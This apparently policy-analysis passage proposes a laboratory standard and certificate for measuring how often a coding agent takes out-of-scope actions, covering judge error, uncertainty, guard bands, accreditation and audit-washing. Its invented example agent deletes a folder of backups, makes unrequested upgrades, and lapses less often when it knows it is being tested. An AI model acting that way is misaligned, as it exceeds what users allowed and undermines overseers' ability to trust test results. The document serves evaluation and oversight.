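| Behavior and decision rule | The laboratory shall count a run if the agent takes at least one action that protocol P's rule classes as out of scope. | Feasible now, once the committee settles the doubtful cases |
| Test conditions | The laboratory shall report the model version, standing instructions, tools, settings and dates, and keep a copy of the whole software environment. | Feasible now for models it can store; for hosted models, feasible after developers agree to keep a version unchanged |
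| Baseline | The laboratory shall judge the agent against the written rule, and run its previous version on the same scenarios. | Feasible now; a reference interval from other companies' models is not feasible |
| Sampling plan | The laboratory shall draw 400 scenarios at random from a secret pool and run the agent four times on each. | Feasible now |
| Judge error rates | A panel shall read every transcript that the judge model flags. The laboratory shall report what share of out-of-scope cases the judge finds. | Reading is feasible now; a trustworthy share is feasible after a commutability study |
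| Interlaboratory results | The laboratory shall report the standard deviation between laboratories from the latest blind comparison. | Feasible after a comparison of about ten laboratories |
| Uncertainty statement | The laboratory shall list each component and give an expanded uncertainty with a coverage factor of 2. | Feasible now, except for the component between laboratories |
| Pass rule | The agent passes only if its measured rate is at or below the limit minus the expanded uncertainty. | Feasible now; evidence for any particular limit is feasible after a study of accidents |
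| Period of validity | The certificate shall lapse after six months, or when the model, its instructions or its tools change. | Feasible now for announced changes; not feasible for every silent one |
| Limits of the result | The laboratory shall print what the result does not show beside the result itself. | Feasible now |

Reporting test conditions requires no new science, but researchers often don't do it. Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored well-known papers on how fully they described their tests. The eight papers about agents averaged 0.38 out of 1, and the four about ordinary question sets averaged 0.66. None of the eight fully identified a container image, a packaged copy of the software in which a test runs. Ghaderi scored the papers alone in one pass, so another reader might give somewhat different scores. The Center for Democracy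 and Technology (CDT, 2025) recommends that assessors disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version of the system they examined.

NIST's documentation draft would only partly help, because it covers a model's architecture and learned weights but not the software around them. Amironesei and Dunietz write that NIST has found no principled basis for including some of the surrounding parts and excluding others. For a coding agent, those parts include the tools and standing instructions, where the 2026 faults in Claude Code originated. A laboratory can avoid the problem by keeping a copy of the model and all the software around it, but must then retest the agent whenever any part changes.

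The baseline clause leaves out a reference interval because too many leading models are related and their rates can differ too widely, as they did in Vaid's experiments.

The sampling plan uses more scenarios and fewer runs of each than the earlier example, which makes the result more precise. Someone also has to check the scenarios. Researchers at Princeton University found that wrong answer keys in a customer-service test had made agents look overconfident, because an agent could confidently solve a task and still be marked wrong. When the researchers kept only verified tasks, almost every agent scored better at predicting when it would fail. In a test of abnormal behavior, a broken scenario could lead an agent to take an action that a working scenario would never have required.

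Nobody has yet run a suitable comparison for the interlaboratory clause. Even a comparison of ten laboratories would give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation between them, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate.

No clause certifies that an agent behaves normally in every use. Similarly, NIST says in an undated draft on its AI measurement work that it does not believe anyone can develop a single meaningful metric for all of AI, and that it will concentrate on the applications where the need is greatest.

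### A certificate for the coding agent

Suppose a laboratory applies the ten clauses to version 4.2 of an imaginary product called Agent K. All the figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Conventional rate of out-of-scope actions under protocol P, version 2, as a share of runs |
| Agent | Agent K 4.2; an annex lists the model's hash, standing instructions, tools and software |
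| Tests | October 5–9, 2026; temperature 0.7; one hour per run; no other agents |
| Sample | 400 secret scenarios, four runs each, 1,600 runs in all |
| Judge and panel | The judge flagged 41 runs; three programmers read them and confirmed 22, three of those by a split vote |
| Judge's sensitivity | 80 percent, from 100 out-of-scope reference transcripts |
| Measured rate | **1.7 percent** (22 / 0.80 = 27.5 runs) |
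| Uncertainty components | Scenarios and runs, 0.50 points; differences between laboratories, 0.30; judge's misses, 0.09 |
| Expanded uncertainty | 1.2 points, coverage factor 2 |
| Limit and outcome | Limit 3.0 percent; passes at or below 1.8 percent; **pass** |
| Previous version, 4.1 | 2.1 percent on the same scenarios; difference −0.4 points, plus or minus 1.1 |
| Most severe action | Deleted a folder of backups (one run) |
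| With a line announcing the test | 0.9 percent, from three confirmed cases in 400 extra runs |
| Valid until | April 9, 2027, or any change to the agent |
| Not shown | Behavior on other kinds of task, in teams of agents, under attack, or when the agent has no reason to suspect a test; the rate of any action rarer than about one run in 500 |

The combined uncertainty is √(0.50² + 0.30² + 0.09²), or 0.59 points, and multiplying it by the coverage factor of 2 gives 1.2 points. The figure for scenarios and runs again assumes a correlation of 0.3 between runs of the same scenario.

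The most worrying entry is the judge's sensitivity, because it was measured on reference transcripts and Agent K's own lapses may be harder to spot. If the judge detected only 60 percent of them, the rate would be 2.3 percent and the agent would fail. The uncertainty of 0.09 points does not cover this possibility, because it allows only for chance among the 100 reference transcripts. With enough money at stake, a laboratory could replace the judge with a person, who could read all 1,600 transcripts in about seven weeks at ten minutes each.

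The line for the most severe action is included because a deleted folder and an unrequested upgrade count equally in a rate. The Princeton researchers recommend that evaluators report worst-case outcomes and the spread of severity as well as the average. The three cases in the announced runs are too few to establish that the agent behaves better when it knows it is being tested, but a buyer should want to see them.

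### Why an agent at 2 percent fails a limit of 3 percent

A laboratory could simply pass any agent whose measured rate was 3 percent or less. But an agent whose true rate was exactly 3 percent would then pass about half the time, and one slightly worse would pass nearly as often. JCGM 106, the guide to conformity decisions that JCGM published in 2012, describes a remedy called a guard band, a safety margin between the limit and the highest result that passes:

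highest passing result = limit − guard band = 3.0 − 1.2 = 1.8 percent

With a guard band equal to the expanded uncertainty, a result of 1.8 percent leaves about a 2 percent chance that the true rate is above the limit. That figure assumes the same uncertainty at every rate, but counts vary more at higher rates, so an agent with a true rate of 3 percent would pass Agent K's test about 5 percent of the time.

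This protection also means that some agents that meet the limit will fail. An agent with a true rate of 2 percent is well within the limit but would pass only about 37 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of passing, the developer would have to bring the true rate down to about 1 percent. Using more scenarios would narrow the guard band, but differences between laboratories contribute 0.6 points on their own, so the highest passing result can't rise above 2.4 percent until laboratories agree more closely.

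Agent K passed, but two more confirmed cases would have made it fail. Its previous version, with a rate of 2.1 percent, would have failed, yet the certificate shows no clear difference between the two versions. Any pass mark will separate some agents whose measured rates don't clearly differ, which is a good reason to print the rate as well as the outcome.

A regulator that wanted to fine developers might put the guard band above the limit instead of below it, as police do when they allow for a speed camera's error before issuing a ticket. In a test of this size, the laboratory would need to measure about 5 percent to be confident that the true rate was above 3 percent. The accurate wording for results between 1.8 and 5 percent is "not shown to meet the limit", because the laboratory hasn't shown that the agent exceeds it either.

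The committee has to choose the 3 percent limit, because the guard band provides no basis for that either. The Princeton researchers point out that aircraft systems must meet different reliability targets depending on how bad a failure would be. The committee could likewise allow unrequested upgrades in 3 percent of runs and the destruction of files in 0.1 percent. But to demonstrate the lower figure with 95 percent confidence, a laboratory would need about 3,000 independent runs with no cases, and Agent K has already had one case in 1,600 runs.

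### What existing documents cover

The closest document to this standard is NIST's draft AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. NIST announced it on January 30, 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and invited comments until March 31. It is probably still a draft, because the news page of NIST's center for AI testing listed no final version in early December. A final version might get a new number, because NIST (2026) has begun numbering its "super intelligence" reports in a 2400 series. The center is also taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring how much AI systems improve what people can do.

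Under AI 800-2, evaluators define their objectives, choose benchmarks, record their settings, analyze the uncertainty, share the details and qualify their claims. Its section on uncertainty draws on Possolo's guide for NIST's own measurements. But the draft concentrates on what models can do, and the Princeton researchers urged NIST to treat reliability as a separate objective.

| Document | Clauses it addresses | Main gap for the coding agent |
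|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Behavior, test conditions, sampling, uncertainty and limits of the result | Mostly about ability, not conduct |
| TEVV-Athlon, or NIST AI 200-2 (draft) | A method for choosing the behavior and the test conditions | Each organization fills in the clauses for itself |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 (draft) | Expected behavior, choice of data, statistical measures and retesting | Written for the robustness of neural networks |
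| International network's guidance (2026) | Test conditions and scoring | Excludes tests of agents and the interpretation of results |
| EU AI Act, Article 15(2) | None directly; it promotes the development of methods | All ten clauses |

*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026) describes an assessment as a set of "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts an organization wants to measure. A laboratory could use protocol P as one of the Events. The framework would help a buyer decide whether out-of-scope actions are worth measuring, and protocol P would make the result comparable with other people's results.

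The draft from ISO/IEC, the joint program of two international standards bodies, has sections on specifying expected behavior, selecting representative datasets and re-evaluating a system in use. It also covers performance drops, which are one kind of departure from a baseline. Its methods suit a classifier that should give the same answer when a picture gets a little darker, but they are less suited to an agent that has 40 chances to exceed its instructions. Companies can already obtain certificates under another standard, ISO/IEC 42001, but those cover how a company manages AI, not how its models behave.

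The guidance from the international network, now abbreviated NAAIMES (2026), refers evaluators to other documents for questions about testing agents, such as how to set up an agent's software and isolated test computer. Those documents include AI 800-2 and METR's example protocol.

Article 15(2) of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness, in cooperation with bodies such as "metrology and benchmarking authorities". The article covers high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring and medicine, and an ordinary coding agent would not usually count as one. Article 55 is more relevant because it requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools". Both articles create demand for a standard like this one, but neither contains a protocol.

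A committee would probably need another source for the clauses on judge error, interlaboratory results and the pass rule. NIST's work on uncertainty is also unfinished. Its report on ARIA 0.1, a pilot evaluation that combined several types of data, listed "capturing and propagating measurement uncertainty" among the work still in development.

### Who would do the testing

Testing laboratories in other fields usually seek accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025. An accreditation body examines whether a laboratory has competent staff, has validated its methods, and can support its statements of traceability and uncertainty. The laboratory must also compare its results with those of other laboratories where it can. NIST accredits private laboratories, including those that test cryptographic products, and could add protocol P to the methods it covers. It would first need the reference transcripts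 and the blind comparison, because an assessor can't check whether a laboratory's results agree with others' until others have run the test.

Singapore has started by accrediting testers. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation* describes a scheme that accredits firms selling tests of generative AI applications and offers them introductions to customers. Accreditation shows that a firm can do technical testing competently, but two competent firms will still get different rates of abnormal behavior if they use different protocols.

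Accreditation also doesn't stop a developer from shopping around for a passing result. Suppose an agent's true rate is 3 percent, and its developer hires five accredited laboratories that each draw their own scenarios. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes the agent is nearly one in four, and the developer can publish that certificate and withhold the other results. A lenient laboratory would also attract more business than a strict one.

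The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) addresses both problems. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, pay them from a pool of industry fees and assign them to developers. A developer then couldn't choose its auditor or threaten to stop paying it. But the fees would be voluntary, so developers who expected to fail could stay out. Buyers could press them to join by asking for a certificate, as they do with cryptographic products.

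The committee that sets the limit should also be separate from the laboratory that tests against it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu criticizes the government's classified tests of hacking ability because the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Liu proposes using federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory as assessors, because they don't depend on developers' money. Those centers already have secure facilities and could test agents that a developer would not send to a commercial laboratory.

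Since autumn 2026, outside assessors have also worked inside two leading developers. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

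Embedded assessors can't replace a laboratory because they don't follow a common method, so a reader can't compare what METR finds at one company with what Transluce finds at another. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes the general point in its title. But embedded assessors could do things that a laboratory can't, such as confirming that the version a developer submitted for testing is the one customers receive, and collecting natural examples of abnormal behavior for the reference transcripts. They might also notice an incident that the company would rather not disclose. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), who want independent institutions to check AI companies, point out that the public learned of the summer's break-ins only because the companies chose to reveal them. An accredited laboratory would not have discovered those incidents, because it sees only the runs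 it carries out itself.

### Whether a certificate would mislead

The most serious objection is that a certificate could make people less safe. Suppose a hospital uses an agent that goes outside its instructions in 3 percent of tasks, and the hospital's programmers check every change and catch 80 percent of these lapses. The lapses they miss, in 0.6 percent of tasks, do some harm. The hospital then buys Agent K, sees the word "pass" and stops checking. If Agent K lapses there at its certified rate of 1.7 percent, nearly three times as many lapses get through as before, even though it lapses less often than the old agent and every number on the certificate is correct.

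A developer might also want a weak certificate. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu coined the term "audit-washing" for the use of weak audit criteria to misrepresent an AI system, and it is cited by NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications. A seller with influence on the committee could press for easy scenarios, a generous limit and a narrow definition of "out of scope", and the resulting certificate would look just like Agent K's.

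Defenders of certification can answer that buyers already rely on much vaguer claims. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) shows how people use scores on GPQA, a respected test of science questions, to support inflated claims about reasoning in general. It advises policymakers to check whether a claim matches what was actually tested. Nobody can do this with a salesman's assurance that an agent is trustworthy. From Agent K's certificate, the hospital's programmers could see that the laboratory never tested the agent in a team or on a live database, and could keep checking that work by hand.

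A narrow claim is safer than an unstated one if people read the whole claim. Two companies negotiating a contract probably would, but the public would mostly see a badge on a website. The committee could refuse to license a badge, forbid the words "safe" and "normal" in advertising, and require anyone who quotes the outcome to give the rate, the limit and the full name of the quantity. Liability might also help. NTIA raises the possibility that courts could hold auditors liable for false assurance, which would give a laboratory a strong reason to describe the limits of its result clearly.

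The committee could also test how buyers react to the certificate before publishing it. It could give one group of hospital managers the certificate with a large "pass" at the top, a second group the same certificate with the limits first, and a third only the seller's brochure. It would then ask each group which tasks they would let the agent do without a human check. If the managers who saw the certificate would let the agent do more tasks unchecked than those who saw only the brochure, the committee would have to redesign or withhold the certificate.
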